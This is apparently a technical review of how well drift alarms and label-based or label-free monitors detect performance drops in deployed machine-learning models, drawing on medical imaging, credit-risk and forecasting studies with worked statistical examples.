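In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real-world shift, the arrival of COVID-19. They followed a chest X-ray classifier that looks for 14 conditions, using 239,235 images taken at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. They tracked its average AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). To detect drift, they took 500 images from each of two 30-day windows, set 30 days apart, and ran an MMD test on compressed versions of the images together with the model's outputs.

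When the first wave arrived, average AUROC hardly moved. The drift test did detect a change, but late. Some of the delay arose because there was a gap between the windows and because, when patient numbers dropped, the researchers lengthened each window until it held 500 images.

The alarm was false when judged by measured accuracy, but the average AUROC may have hidden a risk to patients. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions averaged, so the figure can't show how the model handled the new disease. AUROC also measures only how the model ranks patients, so it can stay level while the scores become too high or too low. And the labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can corrupt labels made this way, in which case the steady AUROC could be wrong.

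Their evidence for hidden harm comes from simulations rather than pandemic data. When they raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for single conditions changed more. (F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that a model finds.) They also found the scores for single conditions very noisy. For the first wave, their main comparison uses the average, which could hide a fall in performance on single conditions, but such a fall is unproven. An alarm that prompted a fresh evaluation would have had some value, though hospitals in spring 2020 already knew that their patients had changed.

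Kore and colleagues also give a good reason to want a drift alarm when measured performance is steady: the measurement may be out of date. Suppose a hospital's patients are 90% men, so each month its staff check the model's alerts for 90 men and 10 women. The alerts are wrong for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, or 9% overall. If the patients become 90% women and the staff go on checking the old mix, they still measure 9%, but the true rate is about 19%. (The paper prints 9.8% and 23%, which don't follow from its own counts.)

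In the simulated shifts, the alarm depended heavily on which patients the researchers added. With 4,000 images per sample, the test detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65 to trigger it. This is partly because adding 5% nearly doubles the share of young patients, from 6% to 11%, but raises the share of over-65s only from 62% to 64%. AUROC stayed fairly stable in most of these shifts, so most of the alarms did not indicate lower average accuracy. With 500 images per sample, the test missed every simulated increase in male patients. It detected the pandemic shift with samples of that size, so that shift must have been much larger.

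Eck and colleagues tested whether any drift statistic could signal trouble in sales-forecasting models on the day of the forecast. The models predicted average sales over the next seven days, so their true error became known a week later. The researchers followed three models for between one and about three weeks in March 2022, and found that the models drifted without losing accuracy.

Every KS test they report was highly significant. With 332,000 records in each sample, a KS distance of 0.0033 is enough for significance at the 5% level, and with 13.5 million, 0.0005 is enough. In their clearest example, the distance between one model's forecasts at training time and 13 days later was 0.065. If a bell curve had moved sideways enough to produce that distance, its PSI would be only about 0.03. Under Lewis's bands, the forecasts would have been correctly classed as stable.

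The forecast errors barely changed, so the data contain false alarms about harm but no harmful periods. A broken monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore have scored perfectly. Eck and colleagues acknowledge that the models' good performance hindered the experiment.

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) examines the fixed bands more directly. Tiwari trained a model to predict defaults, using loans that the online lender Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2016, then compared the following two years with that period.

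| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| PSI, credit utilisation | 0.097 | 0.331 |
| PSI, interest rate | 0.074 | 0.153 |
| Default rate | 23.1% | 15.8% |
| AUROC | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| Precision | 35.4% | 26.0% |
| Recall | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| F1 | 0.464 | 0.371 |

Every input that Tiwari lists was in the stable band in 2017. In 2018, credit utilisation (the share of available credit that borrowers use) jumped past the action threshold, and the interest rate moved into the middle band. Yet AUROC stayed the same, and the overall error rate fell slightly, from 36.0% to 34.6%.

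Precision and F1 dropped sharply, but a lower default rate in 2018 could explain almost all of the drop, so it is weak evidence that the alarm detected harm. When fewer borrowers default, a larger share of a model's warnings will be wrong even if it distinguishes borrowers as well as before. If the model had caught the same percentage of defaulters as in 2017 and wrongly flagged the same percentage of everyone else, the lower default rate alone would have cut precision to about 25% and F1 to about 0.37, almost exactly the observed values.

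The predicted probabilities held up less well. In 2018 they differed from the observed default rates by about 6 percentage points on average. Their squared error was only 4% lower than if every borrower had been assigned that year's overall default rate. Whether these errors did harm depends on how a lender uses the model, because they matter more if it relies on the probabilities than if it only ranks borrowers. PSI doesn't take that use into account.

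Tiwari includes only loans that borrowers had paid off or the lender had written off, which leaves out many recent loans that were still running. The data contain 169,300 loans from 2017 but only 56,311 from 2018. Some of the shift in credit utilisation and some of the fall in defaults may therefore reflect which loans finish early. The two years also provide only one comparison between a year with an alarm and a year without.

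### Alarms in good periods and bad ones

In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) came closer to a full test, because their data include periods when the model's error changed and periods when it didn't. They trained one model to predict disk failures, using about 7 million records from 2015 published by the storage company Backblaze, and another to predict failures of computing jobs in a Google cluster over 29 days in 2011. They labelled a new week of disk data or day of job data as drift if the model's error rate differed from its rate on the previous batch by a statistically significant amount. "Drift" here therefore means a change in error, which is much closer to harm than to a change in distribution.

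They use "specificity" for the share of drifts that an alarm catches and "sensitivity" for the share of stable batches that it leaves alone, the reverse of normal usage, so the table restates their results in plain terms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares.

| Data and alarm | Caught, of batches with changed error | False alarms, of batches with stable error | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
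| Disks, KS test | 72% | 91% | 0.41 |
| Disks, McUDI | 69% | 56% | 0.57 |
| Jobs, KS test | 90% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Jobs, McUDI | 82% | 99% | 0.42 |
| Either, an alarm every time | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

On both datasets, the KS test was more likely to raise an alarm when the error rate had stayed the same than when it had changed. This may be due to chance, since there were few stable batches, but the results give no evidence that the alarm was informative about the model's error. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues conclude that monitoring the distribution accurately captures the moments when drift affects the model, and they recommend it, but an alarm that went off for every batch would also capture all those moments.

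They also tested something close to a typical dashboard by counting how many features had shifted in each batch according to KS tests. Batches whose error rate changed didn't necessarily have more shifted features than batches whose error rate was stable, and some had fewer. They conclude that the count is not a good indicator of degradation. This is the most direct evidence here on univariate input monitoring, although it comes from two datasets and uses a significance test instead of PSI.

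The study's definition of harm sets no minimum change in error rate. A week has about 135,000 disk records, and with samples that large, a rise in the error rate from, say, 1% to 1.1% would count as drift. As described, the test looks for any difference, so an improvement could count too. Under a stricter definition, some of the batches counted as "caught" would be false alarms.

A second experiment measured how much retraining helped. On the disk data, a model that was never retrained had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.91 for one retrained on every batch. The gap was larger on the job data, at 0.83 against 0.87. Retraining only after a KS alarm gave 0.91 on the disk data and 0.86 on the job data. But on the disk data the alarm went off in all 25 batches, so it avoided no retraining. That count is also hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which the same test missed 28% of the changed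 batches.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) had already described input monitoring without labels as unreliable because of false alarms, which it attributed to detectors ignoring what the classifier has learned. It proposed counting the cases about which the classifier is uncertain, and reported significantly fewer false alarms on ten datasets, six of them with induced drift. McUDI, a later method with the same aim, runs the KS test only on features that matter to the model more than average. On the disk data, about 7 of 19 features passed that filter, and the share of stable batches with false alarms fell from 91% to 56%. On the job data, about 9 of 15 passed, and the filter barely helped.

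### Alarms that came with a fall

The most favourable evidence also comes from hospitals. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a model to predict whether a patient on a general medical ward would die within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto and simulated deployment on data from 2019 and 2020. Their monitor needed no labels and used an MMD test to compare the model's outputs on old and new patients.

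The monitor flagged differences in patients' ages, where they had been admitted from, and the type of hospital, as well as changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts they identified lowered either AUROC or a related measure of performance, or both. After the changes in blood testing, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The monitor did not flag a switch by two hospitals to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. This was correct only if the model worked as well after the switch as before.

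These results show that a drift alarm and a loss of accuracy can coincide in real patient data. The researchers chose scenarios they suspected were harmful, so the results can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false. The monitor also tracked the model's output, as lenders originally did with PSI, so the results don't show whether separate checks on each of the model's 91 inputs would be reliable.

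Subasri and colleagues also report that updating the model after each alarm raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. This gain looks implausibly large because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing. In the same study, its scores for the main disease groups ranged from 0.77 to 0.87.

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) trained a loan-default model on loans issued before 2010 and left it unchanged until 2018. Their 1.35 million loans closely match Tiwari's in number and default rate, so the two studies probably share a source. The model's AUROC fell gradually after 2012. Over the nine years it averaged 0.608, against 0.661 for a model retrained every year. They report that the unchanged model's performance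 was least stable in the years with the most input drift.

This evidence only weakly supports drift alarms. The paper's measure of instability counts improvements as well as declines, and nine yearly points are too few to establish much of a pattern. Drift may not explain the whole gap between the two models, because the unchanged model was trained only on the first two and a half years of lending. The paper also reports the drift thresholds for its main policy inconsistently, as 0.029 and 0.053 in one place and as 0.034 and 0.052 in another.

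An alarm that coincides with a fall in performance may not give early warning. Speed should be the main advantage of input checks, since they can run before anyone acts on a prediction. Mougan Navarro (2025) studies this stage in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*.

In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, statistical tests on the data took 6 days to detect drift, while a detector based on forecast errors took 12. The error-based detector caught 92% of the drifts, and the statistical tests raised more false alarms. The six-day lead could matter, because even mild drift raised the forecast error from about 5% to 13%. But the study grades its drifts by size, from a 10–15% shift in distribution to more than 30%, which suggests that at least some were artificial. If so, the tests may not have the same lead on natural drift.

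How much earlier an input test can warn of a problem also depends on how fast labels arrive. Sales figures come in within days, so the test can't warn much sooner than they do. A lender that waits a year for defaults could get the warning many months earlier, provided the test responds to shifts that affect repayment. Neither loan study measures this time difference. Tiwari's model kept ranking borrowers as well as before, and Rahman and Tabassum compare drift with performance in the same year.

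### Tests in live systems

Of these studies, only the one by Eck and colleagues monitored models in use, while the others replayed old data. Live evaluation is also rare in the wider field. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest mostly tool vendors' websites and other non-academic material. Of the 78 that present an approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

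Nearly all the sources without an evaluation (42 of 45) come from outside academic publishing. Some cite usage instead. One vendor has more than 4,000 teams as customers, and another monitors over 10 billion predictions. These figures are not evidence that alarms coincide with harm. The nine live evaluations don't necessarily test this either, since the review also covers data-quality checks, safety filters for chatbots and tools that track response times. Naveed and colleagues list linking detected shifts to model and business outcomes as an open problem. In medicine, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation-based feasibility study, refers to only a small number of recent reports on monitoring in actual operation.

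Drift alarms may work in practice despite the lack of live tests, and companies may have good records that they don't publish. But a team choosing a threshold can't look up how often a PSI above 0.25 preceded a fall in accuracy for models like its own, so it would have to collect that evidence itself.

A study of whether drift alarms coincide with falling performance would have to define a successful alarm. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) criticise evaluations of drift detectors for loosely defined protocols and for leaving the meaning of an alarm ambiguous. Their benchmark sets a limited window for detection and allows for repeated alarms, so that it can score accuracy, speed and stability separately. The length of the window can change the result. The late alarm in the X-ray study would count as a success if the hospital allowed three months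 for detection, but might count as a miss if it allowed three weeks.

Even a team that records everything will be slow to learn how reliably its monitor catches harmful periods. If the monitor catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If a model gets harmfully worse twice a year, collecting those ten periods takes five years. Pooling records from many models would be faster, but only if the teams used comparable tolerances and agreed on how soon an alarm has to come.

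## How well does tracking performance with labels work?

A team that has labels can measure a model's error directly, so it can detect concept shift and ignore harmless drift. But mistakes are fairly rare and partly random, so the team needs many labels to tell a real rise in error from chance.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases and a team wants to detect a rise to 7%. The number of labels it needs is

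n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. Setting z_α to 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, and setting z_β to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching the rise. The answer is about 820 labels. In 820 cases the team would expect 41 errors at the old rate and 57 at the new one, and it would raise an alarm at 52 or more.

| Error rises from 5% to | Labels needed | Time at 100 labels a month |
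|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,120 | 31 months |
| 7% | 820 | 8 months |
| 10% | 150 | 6 weeks |

These figures treat the original 5% as exact. If that rate was estimated from a sample the same size as the current one, the team would need about 1,740 labels in each sample to detect a rise to 7%.

Late labels lengthen the wait. A lender that makes 200 loans a month needs just over four months to make 820, and the last outcomes arrive 12 months after that. It would learn of the rise about 16 months after the rise began, having made some 3,200 loans with the worse model. Doubling the number of loans would shorten the wait by only two months. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) measured the same effect in simulated data. A monitor that detected a changed relation between inputs and answers after 1,300 cases needed 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. Solozobov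 points out that in finance, quality checks and manual validation then delay the release of a replacement model too.

### Checking every day

The calculation above assumes that the team checks the results once, after a number of labels fixed in advance. With a dashboard, people are likely to check every day, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this using simulated data whose true average never changes. An ordinary test designed to give false alarms at most 10% of the time did so when run once, at any sample size. When they reran it as data came in, the share of runs with at least one false alarm quickly passed 10%. If the true error rate is exactly at the limit, an ordinary test is certain to raise a false alarm if it is repeated for long enough.

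A team could divide its 5% error allowance among all future checks, giving smaller shares to later ones. This is valid but wasteful, because it doesn't account for the fact that today's data are mostly yesterday's data with a few more cases. Under one of the schedules that Podkopaev and Ramdas try, the 365th check would be allowed an error probability of about 2 in 10 million, and its margin of error would be three times as wide as a single test's.

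Tests that stay valid however often the team checks the results work like a betting game. Suppose the team will tolerate an error rate of up to 7%. It starts with an imaginary stake of $1, which grows by 23.25% each time the model makes a mistake and shrinks by 1.75% each time the model is right. At an error rate of 7%, the gains and losses balance on average, and below 7% the team tends to lose money. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, if the error rate is 7% or lower, the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the team raises an alarm at $20. If the true error rate is 9%, reaching $20 takes about 1,100 labels on average.

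An ordinary test, used once, would need about 1,090 labels for an 80% chance of showing that a 9% error rate is above 7%. Checking every day therefore takes few extra labels in this example, but I chose the size of the bets to suit a rise to 9%, which a real team wouldn't know in advance.

 

Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds of this kind to test whether the expected loss has risen beyond a tolerance. They compute an upper bound on the model's original loss from labelled data collected before launch, then keep updating a lower bound on its current loss as labels arrive after launch. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm about harm stays below a limit chosen in advance, even if the data keep drifting.

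This caution makes harmful shift harder to detect. In one simulation, the error measured on 1,000 labelled cases before launch had a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on current error had to rise about 7.5 points above that measured error to trigger an alarm.

The test separated harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits, distorted the images in several ways, and tested for a 10-point rise in error. The only consistently harmful distortion was moving the digits to a different position, though to a person this looks like the mildest one. A drift test could have flagged the other distortions too, since they visibly change the images.

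The guarantee limits false alarms, but not how long the test takes to detect a harmful shift. If the team tests the average loss since launch, good early months can mask a recent decline. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee. With a 5% false-alarm limit for each test, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 steps, which is 20 months for monthly checks and 20 days for daily ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts and finds that the expected delay shrinks as the rise in loss grows.

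### Adding machine-made labels

If true labels are scarce, a second model can supply guesses. Zhang and colleagues call their version prediction-powered risk monitoring. In most of their experiments, each time step brings one case with a true label and 15 without. The method then works as follows:

1. A labelling model guesses the correct answer for all 16 cases.
2. The monitor computes the deployed model's average loss on the 15 unlabelled cases, treating the guesses as correct.
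3. On the remaining case, it computes the loss against the true label and against the guess. The difference shows how far the guesses distort the loss.
4. It adds that difference to the average from step 2, and averages the results over all time steps so far.
5. It subtracts a margin of error that holds at every look, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds an upper bound on the original loss plus the tolerance.

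Suppose that over many steps the guesses imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled ones they imply 10%, but the true rate is 7%. The guesses overstate the error by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 9%. The correction works on average however bad the labelling model is. Poor guesses only make the estimate noisier, and the monitor limits that by giving the guesses a weight, η, based on how well they matched the true labels recently:

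estimate = η × (guessed loss, unlabelled) + (true loss, labelled) − η × (guessed loss, labelled)

With the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction of (15/16)ρ², where ρ is the correlation between guessed and true losses. With perfect guesses, one true label would be as informative as 16 true labels without guesses. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the variance by only 23%. Using the guesses also widens the range of values the estimate can take, and the margin of error has to allow for that. The method is faster than using true labels alone only if the drop in variance outweighs the effect of the wider range.

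In the language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered questions from five benchmarks on general knowledge, medicine and common sense. From step 200, they gave it harder questions, chosen because a larger model had answered them incorrectly. The average loss since the start exceeded the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, and the test that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

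So the machine-made labels saved about 30 steps out of a delay of 250. Better labelling models helped more. The best result was with GPT-4.1, where the alarm came at step 450 on average, still 250 steps after the questions changed. With the weakest model tested, it came at step 509. The experiments also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms further. The saving is worthwhile where a true label requires a doctor's time and a guess costs a fraction of a cent, but a steady supply of true labels is still needed.

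Like Lewis's rule, this method compares a number with a fixed threshold, but here the threshold marks a level of harm. A bank that can tolerate two more mistakes per hundred loans sets the tolerance at 0.02 and doesn't have to guess the corresponding PSI. The margin of error also adjusts to the number of labels, which the bands at 0.10 and 0.25 don't.

### What an average leaves out

If the error rate for 5% of customers jumps from 5% to 35%, the overall rate rises by 1.5 points, which is within a 2-point tolerance. The stable average in the X-ray study could also have hidden worse performance for a small group. In a synthetic fraud-detection example from *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), drift moves wrongly declined payments from some groups of customers to others, while the overall decline rate and the fraud loss barely change. *Designing monitoring strategies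 for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) concludes that average performance is not the only thing to monitor, nor necessarily the best.

Monitoring each group separately takes far more labels. If a group makes up 2% of customers, a team that labels cases at random needs 41,000 labels to get 820 from that group. Comparing how often a model misses a disease in two groups is harder still, because only patients who have the disease count. Distinguishing a 30% miss rate from a 35% one takes about 1,400 such patients in each group, or about 7,000 patients per group if a fifth of them have the disease.

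*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a fairness audit for clinical models on synthetic patients. It estimates that detecting a 5-point gap between groups requires roughly 8,000 patients per group, but the median group in its data had 308. Across age groups, the audit found an average gap of 11 points in error rates but no significant result for any of 16 diseases. The smallest gap it could reliably have detected there was 33 points, so the lack of a significant result is very weak evidence that the model performed equally well across age groups.

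The audit also included a monitor that tracked the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those on Medicaid or without insurance. After each window of 1,200 patients, it subtracted the usual gap and a small allowance from the latest gap, added the result to a running total, and raised an alarm when the total crossed a threshold. Roy and colleagues ran it 48 times, on three simulated populations for each disease, and made the model miss more cases in the disadvantaged group from window 20 onward. They set the threshold at several multiples of the gap's pre-shift standard deviation.

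| Threshold | Shifts caught, of 48 | False alarms | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 59 | 1,800 patients |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 27 | 3,000 patients |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 11 | 3,400 patients |

At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from five runs on one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another population. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may fail on the next. This is probably partly because the monitor learned the usual gap from only eight windows. The gap varied by about 5 points from window to window, so an average of eight could easily be off by 1.8 points, more than three times the allowance of half a point. If the estimate were that much too low, the running total would climb steadily even if nothing had changed. A team that monitors harm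 instead of drift therefore still needs a good estimate of the reference.

### Labels that mislead

Labels can give a misleading picture of performance that more labels won't correct. In card fraud detection, investigators check the transactions that the model flags, but most others get a label only days or weeks later, after customers have had time to report fraud. The earliest labels therefore reveal false alarms much better than missed fraud. Relying on these early labels also undermines prediction-powered monitoring, because its correction is reliable only if the cases with true labels are typical of current cases.

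Acting on a model's predictions can also change the outcomes used to measure its performance. Suppose a hospital model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of readmission, and nurses respond with extra care that halves the risk. About 20 patients return, so the predictions look twice as high as they should be. If staff grow to trust the model and act on it more often, its measured error can rise even though it predicts patients' risk without extra care as well as before.

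*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that ignoring this effect can produce too many false alarms. It also uses simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the detection of a real decline. Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining patients are mostly those the model rated low-risk. A test can still be valid if it accounts for patients' characteristics and either treatment decisions depend only on recorded information or the bias stays constant over time. A hospital can't easily verify either condition.

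Human agreement with an AI's findings can be a misleading substitute for true labels, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* shows. Over ten sessions, four readers at one British hospital trust accepted or rejected the findings of two commercial X-ray products. The fitted chance of acceptance rose from about 70% to 83%, although neither product changed. Counting rejections as errors would have made the software appear to improve. The readers may have learned when to trust it or may have stopped checking carefully, but the study lacked the true diagnoses needed to distinguish these explanations. At a second trust, agreement didn't rise.

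### What to do after an alarm

A change in measured performance doesn't show what caused it, and whether a team sees a change can depend on the measure it uses. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, but the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes. A team tracking only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have seen little wrong. Raising every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale removed most of the mismatch, which suggests the lender could have corrected the model without rebuilding it.

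AUROC can also move a lot when the relation between scores and outcomes is stable. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will pay off early. Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments but randomly redrew which loans were repaid early, holding the strength of the relation between scores and outcomes fixed. For a model retrained every year, the redrawn outcomes reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUROC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 to 2025. The intervals around both figures are wide, but much of the monthly movement in AUROC probably reflects chance and the mix of loans.

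Xu therefore tests the overall level of predictions separately from their relation to outcomes. In the later period, the test of the level raised an alarm in January 2018, both for the retrained model and for one left unchanged since 2015. The main test for a weakened relation never raised one. A more flexible test, restarted every month, signaled a decline for the unchanged model in April 2018, so the diagnosis still depends partly on which test is used.

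Oda examines the effect of retraining after every alarm. The benchmark includes artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and answers changes, streams in which only the distribution of inputs changes (pure covariate shift), and streams with no change. Standard detectors that track a model's mistakes also raised alarms on the pure covariate shift, even after Oda had adjusted them to avoid false alarms on unchanged data. Retraining after those alarms used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. On one stream where the relation had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%.

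Oda counts the alarms on covariate shift as misdiagnoses because they imply that the team should retrain. But the detectors only signal that mistakes have become more common, and a covariate shift that raises the error beyond tolerance is still harmful. Retraining might also help more in practice than it did here, for instance if the shift brings in many cases of a kind the model had rarely seen.

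Oda's alternative trains one classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs, and a second that also uses the labels. If adding the labels makes old and new cases easier to tell apart, the relation between inputs and answers has changed. If only the inputs distinguish them, the change is a covariate shift. The monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs on simple streams built for the test, a result compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. Late labels delayed its detection of a changed relation but not of covariate shift, which it detects without labels.

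## Can harm be detected without labels?

The same unlabelled data can be compatible with both low and high error rates, so performance can be estimated without labels only under additional constraints, as *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) acknowledges. The main methods assume different constraints, and each fails under some shifts.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

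Most classifiers give a probability, or confidence, with each prediction. A model is calibrated if its predictions with 85% confidence are right 85% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy, and a team can calculate average confidence without labels. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes a method called difference of confidence, which uses the change in average confidence since the reference data to estimate the change in accuracy.

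Old labelled data can make up for poor calibration. The procedure in *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) sorts old predictions into bins by confidence and records the accuracy in each bin. It then uses the accuracy of a new prediction's bin, instead of the model's stated confidence, as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Suppose a lender's model makes 80% of its predictions with 85% confidence and the other 20% with 60% confidence, and its accuracy on past loans matched its confidence at both levels. Its error rate is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%. An advertising campaign then attracts more borderline applicants, and half the predictions now have only 60% confidence. Later the mix returns to normal, but a recession lowers the accuracy at the two confidence levels to 75% and 50%.

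| | Predictions with 60% confidence | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Campaign (covariate shift) | 50% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Recession (concept shift) | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The estimate is exactly right for the campaign and misses the recession completely, although the recession does more harm.

Covariate shift doesn't guarantee success either, because accuracy at each confidence level also has to stay the same. The 85% could be an average of 90% for salaried applicants and 70% for self-employed ones, with three times as many salaried applicants as self-employed. If the two groups become equal at that confidence level, accuracy there falls to 80% while confidence stays at 85%.

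Garg and colleagues instead choose a confidence cut-off so that the share of old predictions below it equals the old error rate. They then estimate the new error rate as the share of new predictions below that cut-off. In the lender's case, the cut-off would fall between the two confidence levels, since 20% of the old predictions were uncertain and 20% were wrong. After the campaign, this method would estimate an error rate of 50%, while the average of the bins would give the true rate of 27.5%.

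In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov tested the blind spot on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. The tests tracked PSI on the inputs, PSI on the score, prediction uncertainty and the confidence distribution. When Solozobov changed only the labels, none of the four measures moved, as expected, since none of them uses labels. Solozobov also ran two tests with identical changes to the inputs but altered the labels in only one, and the four measures cannot distinguish the two cases.

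### Disagreement between models

Many models can fit the same training data and still make different predictions on other data. If a lender's past borrowers all earned less than $100,000, two models might agree about every one of them but give opposite answers for someone who earns $300,000. Such disagreement suggests that the old data aren't enough to determine the answer for the new case.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test called Detectron. According to *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025), Detectron fine-tunes extra classifiers to agree with the deployed model on familiar data but disagree with it on a new sample. This is difficult if the new sample resembles the familiar data, so success suggests a covariate shift.

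Detectron needs the original training data and a new round of fine-tuning for every batch. A hospital may not be allowed to keep the data, or may lack the computing power. D3M, the method of Nguyen and colleagues for detecting model failures without labels, avoids both requirements by preparing its alternatives in advance:

1. **Training.** The last layer of the network produces a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single set. The model's prediction comes from the average, and the software can also draw alternatives from the distribution, which amounts to trying different last layers.
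2. **Calibration.** The software takes a batch of held-out old cases, without labels, and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions. It counts how often each set differs from the model's own predictions and records the highest rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deployment.** The software does the same with a batch of current cases. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate reaches the 90th percentile of the 1,000 recorded rates.

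For instance, if the highest disagreement was below 12 cases in 90% of the old batches of 50, a new batch with 15 would set off the alarm. On data that haven't shifted, the alarm should go off about 10% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to make a model worse. A heart-disease model received data from hospitals in other places, an image classifier received newly collected photos, and a cancer detector received tissue slides from another hospital. The table shows the share of 50-case batches in which each method raised an alarm.

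| Method | What it looks at | Heart disease | Photos | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | Alternative last layers | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | Classifiers fine-tuned to disagree | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble | Uncertainty of several networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Classifier two-sample test | Whether a classifier can tell old cases from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Distance from typical members of each class | 66% | 4% | 89% |
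| Black box shift detection | Distribution of the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | Similarities between pairs of cases | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| H-divergence | Fitted distributions of old and new cases | 37% | 4% | 23% |

The shift in the photos is subtle, and only the methods based on disagreement or uncertainty did clearly better than chance at detecting it. With 200 cases per batch, D3M detected each of the three shifts at least 99% of the time.

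These rates are probably higher than a hospital would get. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly for their detection rate on the harmful shifts, which a team can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only runs whose false alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. A team could apply the same filter before launch, but it would have to recalibrate whenever a run missed the 10% limit. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease with 50 cases.

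The test on harmless shift used hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to each following half-year up to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M kept a low false alarm rate compared with the other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing shares of patients over 85, whose death rate was nearly ten times as high. Performance fell clearly, and every method raised the alarm. D3M's advantage on these records was therefore fewer false alarms, but the evidence for it comes from a single dataset. (An appendix swaps which of the two shifts was harmful, apparently by mistake.)

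The theory behind D3M supports only part of what a monitor should do. If there is no concept shift and the true rule is one of the alternatives, a rise in the model's error means that the true rule disagrees with the model more often than before, so there is disagreement for D3M to find. D3M can still miss the rise if another alternative already disagreed with the model just as much on the old data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate then drops to roughly the false alarm rate, and they recommend a more accurate base model as the remedy.

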